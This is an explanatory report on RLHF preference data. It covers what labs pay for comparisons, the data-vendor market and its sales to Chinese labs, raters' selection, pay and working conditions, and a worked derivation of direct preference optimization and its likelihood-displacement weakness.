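Labs don't publish what they pay for preference data, and the best-known public estimate comes from an outsider. Lambert first estimated that the data for Llama 2-Chat cost around $20 million. Within days, he lowered this to about $8 million in Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* because he had mixed up prompts and turns.

A turn is one message from the user and the reply to it. Lambert counted four turns per prompt, where "prompt" means the opening request and the conversation that follows. If the vendor charges by the prompt and the rater compares two replies at every turn, the buyer gets four comparisons for one payment:

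$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{number of comparisons}}{\text{turns per prompt}} \times \text{price per prompt}$$

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, or about 355,000 prompts at four turns each. A total of $8 million would therefore be about $22.60 per prompt, or $5.64 per comparison. The first estimate comes to $14.10 per comparison, as if raters had started a new conversation for each one.

These unit prices are calculated from the totals, since Lambert's correction gives only those. Dividing $20 million by four gives $5 million, which doesn't match his correction, so he presumably also changed another assumption, such as the price. The safest estimate is that Meta paid between $5 million and $10 million.

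Lambert expected the whole Llama 2 project to cost $20 million to $45 million, which would put preference data at 18% to 40% of the budget. That was a large share for a stage of training that many outsiders still considered a minor final step.

Lambert thought Meta had likely spent "$10-20 million plus" on preference data for the final Llama 3.1 model, excluding the experiments that led to it. He based this on the Llama 2 numbers and on rumors, so it is a looser estimate than the first. But heavy spending would fit Meta's priorities. Thomas Scialom, who led alignment work on Llama 3, said he would spend "100%" of his alignment data budget on preferences because RLHF scales better, costs less and generally gives better results.

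Newer kinds of data cost much more. 硅星人Pro reports that Chinese labs receive quotes of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440) for one record of a user's behavior in an application, and about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a record of every step in a complete piece of work. The latter costs as much as roughly 260 of Llama 2's comparisons. According to the investment researchers at Sacra, contract prices at AfterQuery, an American vendor, depend on how hard the field is, how complex the environment is and how much work experts have to do.

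### How the market grew

Scale AI began by labeling images for self-driving cars. By 2018 this work had become crucial to Uber, the vehicle startup Aurora and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, according to Forbes (2025). Scale's revenue was just under $3 million when the venture firm Index Ventures led an $18 million investment in it that August. By June 2019 its customers included Toyota, Honda and Waymo.

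Scale had a workforce and a way of managing it before chatbot developers needed either. It used contractors in poor countries for fairly simple tasks, a model that TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* describes as typical of the early AI boom. Comparing chatbot answers requires a good command of the language and often some knowledge of the subject, so cheap labor was less of an advantage for that work.

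Surge AI, founded by the former Google and Meta engineer Edwin Chen, built its business on that difference. It recruited more selectively than Scale, checked quality more strictly and paid raters better. *Feeding the machine* reports that Surge has been profitable since its launch, and that its 2024 revenue passed $1 billion, compared with a reported $870 million at Scale. Forbes, as cited by Z Finance, puts Surge's revenue at about $1.2 billion. Surge reached this revenue without raising outside capital.

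In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale in a deal that valued the company at over $29 billion. A data vendor sees which skills a lab is working on and what it considers a good answer, so Scale's other customers now had to share their training plans with a company nearly half owned by a competitor. Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave, according to a Reuters report cited in Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*. Buteau concludes that neutrality had become part of what a vendor sells. OpenAI also stopped buying from Scale, according to the market-news service AllMind.

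Surge tried to profit from the departures. Reuters' *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion capital* reported in July 2025 that Surge was seeking a valuation of more than $15 billion. Later reports put the valuation at $24 billion or $25 billion, but AI CERTs, a certification company that compared the reports, notes that these figures reflect negotiations, not completed deals.

Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 as a recruitment company that used AI interviews to match foreign engineers with technology companies. It switched to supplying professionals to produce training data because so many AI developers asked for them. About 30,000 people now work through its platform each week. Competitors such as Turing, micro1 and Handshake AI also sell expert work, and Handshake has hired around 800 experts as full-time employees.

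The most detailed recent accounts of any vendor's finances are about Mercor. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a financial document that The Information obtained. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than a year earlier and more than in all of 2025. By June its annualized revenue was $2 billion. In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation, as its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

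Investors are making similar bets in China. UniPat, a vendor less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating in September 2026 to raise about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, with Alibaba and Tencent among the investors. Z Finance is skeptical of such valuations because it estimates the core Chinese budget for advanced data at no more than about 2 billion yuan ($300 million) a year.

### Sales to Chinese labs

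Chinese labs also buy from American vendors, and Forbes reported on 5 August 2026 that the six largest spend about $500 million a year. That number is secondhand. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, Forbes got it from two data-labeling entrepreneurs, who said they had it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers all data labeling, not just preference data.

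Known sales by individual vendors account for less than a fifth of the estimate. AfterQuery has at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers, and Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese labs, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. At Mercor's June rate, 2% would be $40 million a year, which brings the total to $90 million. Either other vendors sell a great deal to China or the estimate is too high. The estimate is also well above Z Finance's figure for the Chinese budget, though the two may not measure the same thing.

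The evidence that the trade exists is better than the evidence of its size. On 11 November the newsletter ChinaTalk named nine vendors, including Surge, Mercor, Turing and AfterQuery, in connection with work for Chinese labs. EconoTimes stresses that the evidence varied from company to company. ChinaTalk had seen data indicating that Mercor sold software engineering environments to Alibaba. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold environments to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these environments did much to improve the models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

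Selling training data to Chinese AI labs has become a political issue in the United States. According to King (2026), in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, told the New York Post that vendors must give up this work if they want government contracts. In early December the founders of micro1 and Scale publicly criticized Mercor over its Chinese sales. According to Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, Mercor's chief executive confirmed that it has Chinese clients, but said they account for less than 1% of revenue and denied helping anyone copy American models. Osawa, in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, reported that Mercor nevertheless plans to open an Asian office to win more customers, including Chinese labs.

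### Whether good data is a lasting advantage

The worry about China assumes that this data matters a lot, and Kannegieter argues in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that it does. Labs have already used most of the public web, so further progress in fields such as medicine and law depends on experts who can write down what isn't on it. On this view, expert data is one of the main things keeping leading American labs ahead of their competitors.

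Mercor has published a test that offers some support for this. Its specialists wrote 1,928 tasks to train Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model, whose first-attempt success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. That is a large gain from a small dataset, but Mercor sells such tasks and ran the test itself. The result is also weak evidence of how the model would perform on work that differs from the training tasks.

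This kind of advantage is also easy to lose. In March 2026 the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor. According to the blogger ajing (2026), the data reportedly included rubrics and preference annotations for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others, which suggests that labs were still buying preference data long after the turn to expert tasks. Kannegieter notes that the asking price was allegedly $1 million, while Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, reportedly because it was concerned that the breach had exposed its methods.

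Forbes described standardized datasets that vendors can offer to several buyers. Vendors are tempted to resell a finished dataset because doing so costs almost nothing, but a lab gains no lead from data that its competitors can also buy.

The case that vendors have a strong position is even weaker. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Labs can switch vendors quickly, and a startup can go from nothing to $10 million in annual revenue on a few contracts. The Information concludes that these companies seem to have no long-term defense against competitors. In another Information article, *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*, Palazzolo points out that customers have occasionally cut their spending.

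So far, automation has changed what vendors sell more than how much they sell. Models took over many of the demonstrations and can now make some of the comparisons, but Mercor's revenue kept growing because labs started buying work that models couldn't yet do or judge. Vendors therefore have to keep finding more difficult kinds of work to offer. Anthropic alone had reportedly considered spending more than $1 billion on training environments, according to AllMind's *Silicon Valley bets big on ‘environments’ to train AI agents*.

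In material meant for investors, Mercor forecasts a gross margin of 46% next year and 56% by 2030. It expects AI labs, which supplied 91% of its revenue in early 2026, to supply less than a third by that year, as ordinary companies start to train and test their own models. Two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors, so reaching these margins would require Mercor to charge more, use fewer people for the same work, or pay them less.

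## The people who rate the answers

Mercor's contractors now spend much of their time writing tasks and grading criteria. The original job in RLHF is simpler. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. What the reward model learns from that choice depends on the rater's guidelines and on how the lab selects and pays its raters.

### One comparison from start to finish

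Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen for a sore back while on blood pressure pills, and the model writes two answers. Answer A is a confident yes, with a dose, a schedule and three stretches to try. Answer B is two sentences long. It warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and interact with some blood pressure pills, and suggests asking a pharmacist.

On the labeling screen that Ouyang and colleagues show for InstructGPT, raters scored each answer from 1 to 7, ticked a box if it gave harmful advice, and ranked the answers. The screen also kept a running total of the time they spent.

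Most of that information never reaches the reward model. In *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of what developers have published about this kind of training, Chalkidis (2025) notes that OpenAI's researchers don't mention using the scores and tick boxes in training. The reward model gets the prompt, the two answers and the fact that B won. Only patterns across thousands of other comparisons can show whether B won for being accurate, cautious or short.

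### How the guidelines change the winner

OpenAI told the raters producing InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness first, so a rater could reasonably pick answer A, which gives the user a direct reply and a plan. For its final tests of the model, OpenAI told raters that truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness for most tasks.

As an exception, the later guidelines let raters prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or slightly more harmful and the subject was not high-stakes. OpenAI listed medical advice as high-stakes, so B wins under these rules. The same careful rater could therefore give opposite labels to the same pair, depending on which instructions were in force. For borderline cases, OpenAI told raters to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant helping them with the task.

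Anthropic gave its raters more freedom. According to Chalkidis, for its 2022 assistant the company mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what counted as helpful or honest, hoping that a variety of views would improve the data. In separate sessions on harm, workers tried to provoke bad answers and then chose the *more* harmful of the two.

Unclear instructions do more damage than careless raters. Raters' individual mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a misleading instruction pushes all raters in the same direction. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, warns that this can systematically bias the feedback and then the model.

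### Screening and pay

OpenAI's screening favored people who judged answers the way its researchers did. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, with a cutoff of roughly 75% agreement with the researchers' own labels. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, and the researchers looked for an average grade of about 6 out of 7. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates for which groups they felt able to recognize sensitive topics.

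Screening did not make the raters more consistent with one another. The screened raters agreed 72.6% of the time, while a second group from the same vendors, who had skipped the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The screening probably mainly brought raters' judgments closer to the researchers'. Anthropic, by contrast, picked the most prolific of the workers it found on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace and did not filter them by agreement.

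Pay affects who takes the work and how carefully they can do it. The evidence for this comes largely from people in the business. According to *Feeding the machine*, Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, had been dismayed in earlier jobs by data full of mistakes from badly paid workers without the right background. Chen has an interest in making this complaint because he now sells a more expensive alternative, but it is plausible.

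Raters under pressure can also use a chatbot to do their work. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts lost their jobs for using AI tools, and that the agencies involved manage more than 10,000 people. If a lab doesn't notice, it trains on a model's judgments instead of the human judgments it paid for.

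### What 73% agreement means

OpenAI's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In the company's earlier summarization project, researchers also agreed with one another 73% of the time, give or take 4 points. People often disagree about which of two texts is better, so the raters' agreement rate does not show that they were careless.

A simple model shows what this does to the data. Suppose that every comparison has an answer most raters would choose, and that each rater picks it with probability $p$. Two raters agree when both pick it or neither does:

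$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Setting this to 0.73 gives $p \approx 0.84$, so about one label in six goes against the majority. But two raters would also agree 73% of the time if all raters agreed on 46% of the comparisons and split evenly on the other 54%.

A lab can distinguish these cases only if several people judge each pair. OpenAI had only one contractor judge most pairs, to save money, so it could not tell from its training data where raters disagreed.

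The distinction matters because disagreement can be noise or a real difference in taste. If a rater misreads an answer, the bad label is noise, and more data reduces its influence. Real differences do not average out in the same way. Imagine that 60% of raters prefer short answers to a certain kind of question and 40% prefer detailed ones. The reward model fits those choices best when it scores the short answer higher by

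$$\log \frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

The score doesn't depend on who is asking. PPO then makes the higher-scoring answer more likely, and with a KL penalty as light as OpenAI's, an advantage of 0.41 points is enough to outweigh the penalty for a very large shift in probability. Training can therefore produce a model that gives nearly everyone the short answer, even though 40% of the raters wanted a different one.

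Ouyang and colleagues suggested that the raters' average preference may be the wrong target when, for example, a text mainly affects a minority group, and that the choices of raters from that group might deserve more weight.

### Whose preferences these are

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their training fitted GPT-3 to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their raters and themselves, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

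An anonymous survey gives some idea of the raters, though only 19 of about 40 replied. Of those who did, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. Almost all the text they worked on was in English.

OpenAI's researchers and customers also shaped the ratings. The researchers wrote the guidelines and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. Customers wrote most of the prompts whose answers the raters compared, and for most of the project those customers came from a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees. The raters could not see why a customer wanted an answer. They were also paid, which may have led them to choose the answers they thought OpenAI wanted.

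Other projects used quite different raters. Those for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's summarization paper, were more likely to be White and American. Anthropic's raters were all in the United States, and 68% were White. Yet Anthropic later wrote that it had used Constitutional AI to align Claude with "human values", a broader claim than OpenAI's researchers were willing to make. Anthropic can point to its written principles, some of which draw on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but its own staff chose them.

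### Who does the work

Outside China, raters find work in several ways, and their pay varies enormously.

**Crowd platforms** let people sign up online and take tasks when there are any. Scale built Remotasks for jobs such as drawing boxes around stop signs, and later launched Outlier for chatbot work. Scale has managed hundreds of thousands of workers worldwide. Surge's platform, DataAnnotation, pays around $30 an hour, according to *Feeding the machine*. Uber joined the market in October 2025, when it bought a Belgian labeling startup and began offering its American drivers annotation work to do when they aren't driving.

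**Outsourcing firms** employ people in offices, often in countries with low wages. Sama, based in San Francisco, has staff in Kenya, Uganda and India. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, found that Sama's workers on one OpenAI project took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Some firms started with other kinds of remote work. Pareto, for instance, began in 2020 by offering executive assistants based in the Philippines and now sells training data.

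Some American **contract raters for Google** have organized through the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), named after Google's parent company. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union and the nonprofit TechEquity, collects the experiences of American data workers. Google has published little about its raters. In its Gemini report, it wrote that it considers diversity of age, gender presentation and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, but it did not specify whether these include preference data.

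Domain experts earn the most. Katya, the Mercor worker whose project stopped after two days, first came across Mercor through an ad for writing work at $45 an hour and up, according to 凤凰网's feature. She found it suspicious and didn't apply until a message invited her to some weeks later. She had lost her career in content marketing partly because of AI. In early 2024 Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers at once. Lawyers, doctors and consultants followed, and a single grading rubric can take one of them ten hours or more.

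According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), expert work attracts professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees who do it as a side job, and new graduates with advanced degrees who can't find anything else. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) calls this market a "bonanza" and "bleak", because startups are paying people to teach models their own professions.

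### What the Sama workers did

According to Perrigo, about three dozen workers on the Sama project read passages of text and labeled them for sexual abuse, hate speech or violence. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector, which it later built into ChatGPT to catch toxic output. The detector could also help remove toxic text from training data. This was a different job from RLHF, although people often cite the project as proof that Kenyans on less than $2 an hour did the RLHF for ChatGPT.

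Such a label records what a passage contains, while an RLHF comparison records which of two answers a person prefers. Training a reward model requires comparisons. Both jobs helped make the same product safe to sell, so people understandably confuse them.

The project began in November 2021. Three workers told Perrigo that they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes, and that some passages were longer than 1,000 words. All four workers he interviewed said the material had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene involving a child. The workers described the counseling sessions as rare and unhelpful.

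OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. The most junior workers, who made up most of the teams, earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of around $70 because the content was explicit. For comparison, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour.

Sama disputed several of these points. It said that the quota was 70 passages per shift, that workers took home $1.46 to $3.74 an hour, and that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. It also said that workers could see licensed therapists individually at any time. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. Perrigo's pay figures are well supported, because he had seen payslips and hundreds of pages of internal documents. For the quota and the quality of the counseling, the only evidence is the conflicting accounts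 of the workers and the company.

Sama ended the arrangement in February 2022, eight months early. It said the reason was a separate OpenAI request for images, some of them illegal. Employees said managers had also blamed an earlier TIME article about Sama's work for Facebook. Most of the workers moved to jobs without the bonus, and some lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the work had been a way to provide for their families.

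RLHF raters also see disturbing text, though usually less of it. About 7% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model involved sensitive content. Raters at Anthropic and Meta tried to get the models to give harmful answers.

Other reporting on AI labor covers a similar mix of jobs. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an article by the news agency AFP published in Dawn, gives the example of people who sort and annotate material so that a model can learn to write autopsy reports. This work sounds more like preparing examples than comparing answers.

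### Complaints and replies

The American workers in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's report complained of low wages, unpaid training and long waits for tasks. They also described time pressure, unclear standards for judging their work, and a lack of benefits and mental health protection. They did value the job's flexibility, which is the usual argument in its favor.

Several of these complaints concern workers' legal status. In the United States, employees are generally entitled to a minimum wage and overtime, while independent contractors are not. *Feeding the machine* reported in late 2025 that workers in California were suing Surge for unpaid wages and for misclassifying them as contractors, and that Scale faced claims of wage theft there. The Scale engineers Mercor had recruited also complained of missing pay, which helped persuade Mercor to sell directly to the labs.

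The work is insecure even when it pays better. Katya had been saving for the first and last months' rent on an apartment when her project disappeared. Mercor offered her another job on a Sunday evening, with a training call 45 minutes after she signed. She took it and worked until she had to sleep.

The best evidence on the other side comes from OpenAI's survey of the InstructGPT raters. Of the 19 who responded, 17 agreed that their pay was fair and none disagreed. All were glad to have done the work, though about a third found it repetitive. The survey was anonymous, but it was voluntary and run by the company paying them. It covered a small team that had direct contact with researchers, so it is a poor guide to conditions on a platform with tens of thousands of workers.

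Critics want AI companies to take responsibility for conditions at their suppliers. The Cairo Review's *AI's Dark Secrets* (2026) argues that multinationals must protect data workers around the world and answer for their wellbeing. In the Sama case, OpenAI replied that the supplier handled such matters. Similarly, Anthropic has written that the data platforms it uses are responsible for "engaging and managing" workers. Google has written that its data collection meets its own best practices, which draw on guidance from the Partnership on AI. That coalition, which includes OpenAI, has warned of "the precarious working conditions these workers face".

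### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely check such assurances. Chalkidis examined the documents for six model families and found that nearly all the useful information on raters came from papers published in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI described the hiring and screening for InstructGPT in detail but published nothing about either for GPT-4 or its successors. Chalkidis suggests commercial secrecy as one reason. Another may be that developers now prefer to write about new abilities.

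Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on what they make public, has included data labor since it began in 2023. The first version scored developers on whether they disclosed the wages they paid for that labor, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers how a developer's main data workers are paid, where they are and what protections they have.

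That question is one of 12 about how companies acquire data. The results for all 12 together were:

| Developer | Share of data acquisition points earned |
|---|---|
| IBM | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% |
| Writer | 58% |
| Google, Meta | 33% |
| Anthropic | 25% |
| Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek | 17% |
| OpenAI | 8% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% |

OpenAI earned one point out of 12. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned none, so they did not adequately disclose their labor practices. The scores in between also cover topics such as web crawling and licensed data, so they do not show how open each company was about its workers.

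The average score on the whole index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the drop may come from stricter criteria, since 55 of the 100 questions were new. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. IBM's perfect score on data shows that a developer can publish this information, although IBM sells mainly to businesses and has less at stake in the competition to build the best chatbot.

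## Direct preference optimization and why it needs no reward model

After raters compare responses, a lab that follows the InstructGPT recipe has to train a reward model and then run PPO. In May 2023, a Stanford group merged these two stages in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), which derived a single loss that trains the chat model directly on the comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO) matched or beat PPO in the group's own tests, and developers of open-weight models soon adopted it.

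The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to its central idea that a chat model's probabilities, compared with those of the model it started from, can serve as reward scores.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the objective that PPO maximizes. Without OpenAI's extra term for GPT-3's original training data, this is the expected reward minus the KL penalty:

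$$E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \beta\, g_\pi(x,y)\big], \qquad g_\pi(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point, usually the SFT model. The log-ratio $g_\pi$ is positive if an answer has become likelier than it was under the reference model, and negative if it has become less likely. PPO approaches the maximum gradually, by generating answers and adjusting. But if the reward is fixed, there is an exact formula for the best possible model, which researchers knew before DPO:

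$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the reward. It then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, equally likely at the start, with rewards of 1 and 0. If $\beta$ is 1, the products are $0.5 \times e \approx 1.36$ and 0.5, so the better answer's probability becomes 1.36/1.86, or 73%. The objective then equals 0.62, compared with 0.50 if the model didn't change. If the model always gave the better answer, the objective would be only 0.31, because the added KL penalty would outweigh the extra reward. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is much lighter. The better answer's factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and its probability rises above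 99.9%.

The formula is correct because the objective equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{100}$ possible answers of 100 tokens.

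The second step turns the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, g_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the example with $\beta = 1$, the first term for the better answer is $\log(0.73/0.5) \approx 0.38$ and the second is $\log 1.86 \approx 0.62$. They add up to 1, the original reward. For the worse answer, the terms are −0.62 and 0.62, which add up to 0.

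The third step puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts a rater's choice from the gap between two scores. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they have the same $Z(x)$, and it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(\beta\, g_{\pi^*}(x,y_w) - \beta\, g_{\pi^*}(x,y_l)\big)$$

The impossible sum is gone, and only probabilities that a language model can compute remain.

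In the last step, the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, takes the place of the unknown best model. Training fits it to the raters' choices, and the loss for one comparison is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, g_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w) - \beta\, g_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is the loss that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT's reward model, with the score replaced by $\beta\, g_{\pi_\theta}$, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward.

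### One comparison in numbers

An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so it is negative. The closer it is to zero, the more likely the answer. The table shows the loss for one pair of answers with $\beta = 0.1$. The chosen answer is the one the rater preferred, and the margin is the quantity inside $\sigma$.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Margin | Loss |
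|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −12 | −10 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −11 | −11 | 0.2 | 0.598 |
| Both fall | −13 | −14 | 0.3 | 0.554 |

In the second row, the chosen answer has gained 1 and the rejected one has lost 1. The difference is 2, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives a margin of 0.2. In the third row, the chosen answer has lost 1 and the rejected one has lost 4, so the difference is 3 and the margin is 0.3.

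Each training step raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, with a weight proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. This weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.45 at a margin of 0.2, and it approaches zero as the margin grows. As in reward-model training, the pairs the model ranks most wrongly get the largest weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could cause the model to degenerate.

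### What DPO removes and what it keeps

DPO removes two of the four networks in an RLHF run, the reward model and the one that estimates what score to expect. The reference model's probabilities never change, so a developer can compute them once and store them. This halves peak memory use, according to Lambert's textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*. The loss takes about four lines of code.

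The model also doesn't generate answers during training, which saves a great deal of computation. DPO doesn't need PPO's settings either, such as the limit on how much the model can change in one update.

DPO still needs preference data, which costs as much to collect as before. It also needs a reference model, a value for $\beta$ and the Bradley-Terry assumption about how scores turn into choices. Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model for one of their datasets, so they first trained a reference model on the chosen answers. In one experiment they tried values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 5.

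A drawback of DPO is that it learns only from a fixed dataset, whose answers may have come from an older or entirely different model, whereas PPO uses scores for the answers the model is writing now. Meta had kept collecting new comparisons for Llama 2-Chat to avoid a similar mismatch between the data and the current model.

Other researchers were also trying to avoid reinforcement learning at the time. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes SLiC-HF, which trains the model to make the chosen answer more likely than the rejected one by a set margin. It came out slightly before DPO, but Lambert writes that it didn't catch on because of "a combination of luck and effectiveness."

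### Why the chosen answer can become less likely

The third row of the table shows DPO's best-known weakness. The loss is lower than in the second row, yet the chosen answer has only 37% of its original probability. This can happen because the loss depends only on the margin, which also grows when the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor than the chosen answer's.

The chosen answer's probability can fall even though every training step pushes it up, because the same parameters determine both answers' probabilities. If the two answers are similar, pushing down the rejected one can also lower the chosen one.

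The lost probability has to go to other answers. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Razin and colleagues produced both kinds by training models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. They explain this through the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a language model uses to represent tokens. Training favors tokens whose vectors point in the same direction as the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have much in common, so subtracting "Never" from "No" can leave a vector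 that points toward "Yes".

The effect also appeared in a more realistic test, in which Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Meta's chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the training pairs whose two answers had the most similar representations in the model prevented this, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

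Displacement can also continue over several passes through the data. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained the same Llama model to summarize Reddit posts, going through the data four times. Of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% became even less likely in every later one. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one pass, but only 34.7% after four. With a modified loss that reduced the displacement, the win rate stayed at about 51%. This suggests that displacement contributed to the decline, although ordinary overtraining could explain part of it.

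The problem is probably worse in mathematics, where few answers are correct and any probability a correct answer loses is likely to go to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO tended to make models worse at math and reasoning.

A common remedy, which Razin and colleagues also tested, is to add an SFT term that rewards the model for keeping the chosen answer likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) used this term with a variant of DPO on a 4-billion-parameter model that handled questions about company filings. The chosen answers stayed about as likely as before, and more than 96% of the margin came from making the rejected ones less likely.

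Yuan's model still lost some of its abilities. Its accuracy at extracting details from a filing hardly changed, but its accuracy at sorting questions into five categories fell by 30 points. The sorting task required only a label, while most of the chosen answers in the training data were long prose. Yuan did not run the experiment without the SFT term, so it is unclear how much the term helped.

### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

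Rafailov and colleagues proved that rewriting the reward loses nothing in principle. Any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent of the form $\beta\, g_\pi$, differing only by an amount that depends on the prompt. DPO and RLHF therefore share an optimum under four conditions:

1. Raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.
2. The data has enough labels and covers the possible answers.
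3. The language model is flexible enough to represent the best solution.
4. Training actually reaches that solution.

Real training departs from all of these assumptions. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single score, so it can't describe raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A standard reward model makes the same assumption, so this explains little of the practical difference between DPO and RLHF with a reward model.

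The number of labels per pair matters more. If 73% of raters prefer one answer, the DPO loss is smallest at a margin of 1, because $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. But labs often pay for only one judgment per pair, as OpenAI did for most of InstructGPT's data. The data then looks as if everyone agreed, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarizes an argument that fitting a separate reward model to the same labels helps prevent such extremes. Without one, DPO can produce a model that gives almost the same answer every time.

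Incomplete coverage helps explain displacement. In RLHF, the KL penalty applies to anything the model might write. Pipano and colleagues showed that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective, in which the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as every answer in it, the best solution to the weaker objective cuts each answer in the dataset to 37% of its original probability or less. The third row of the table shows a fall to 37%.

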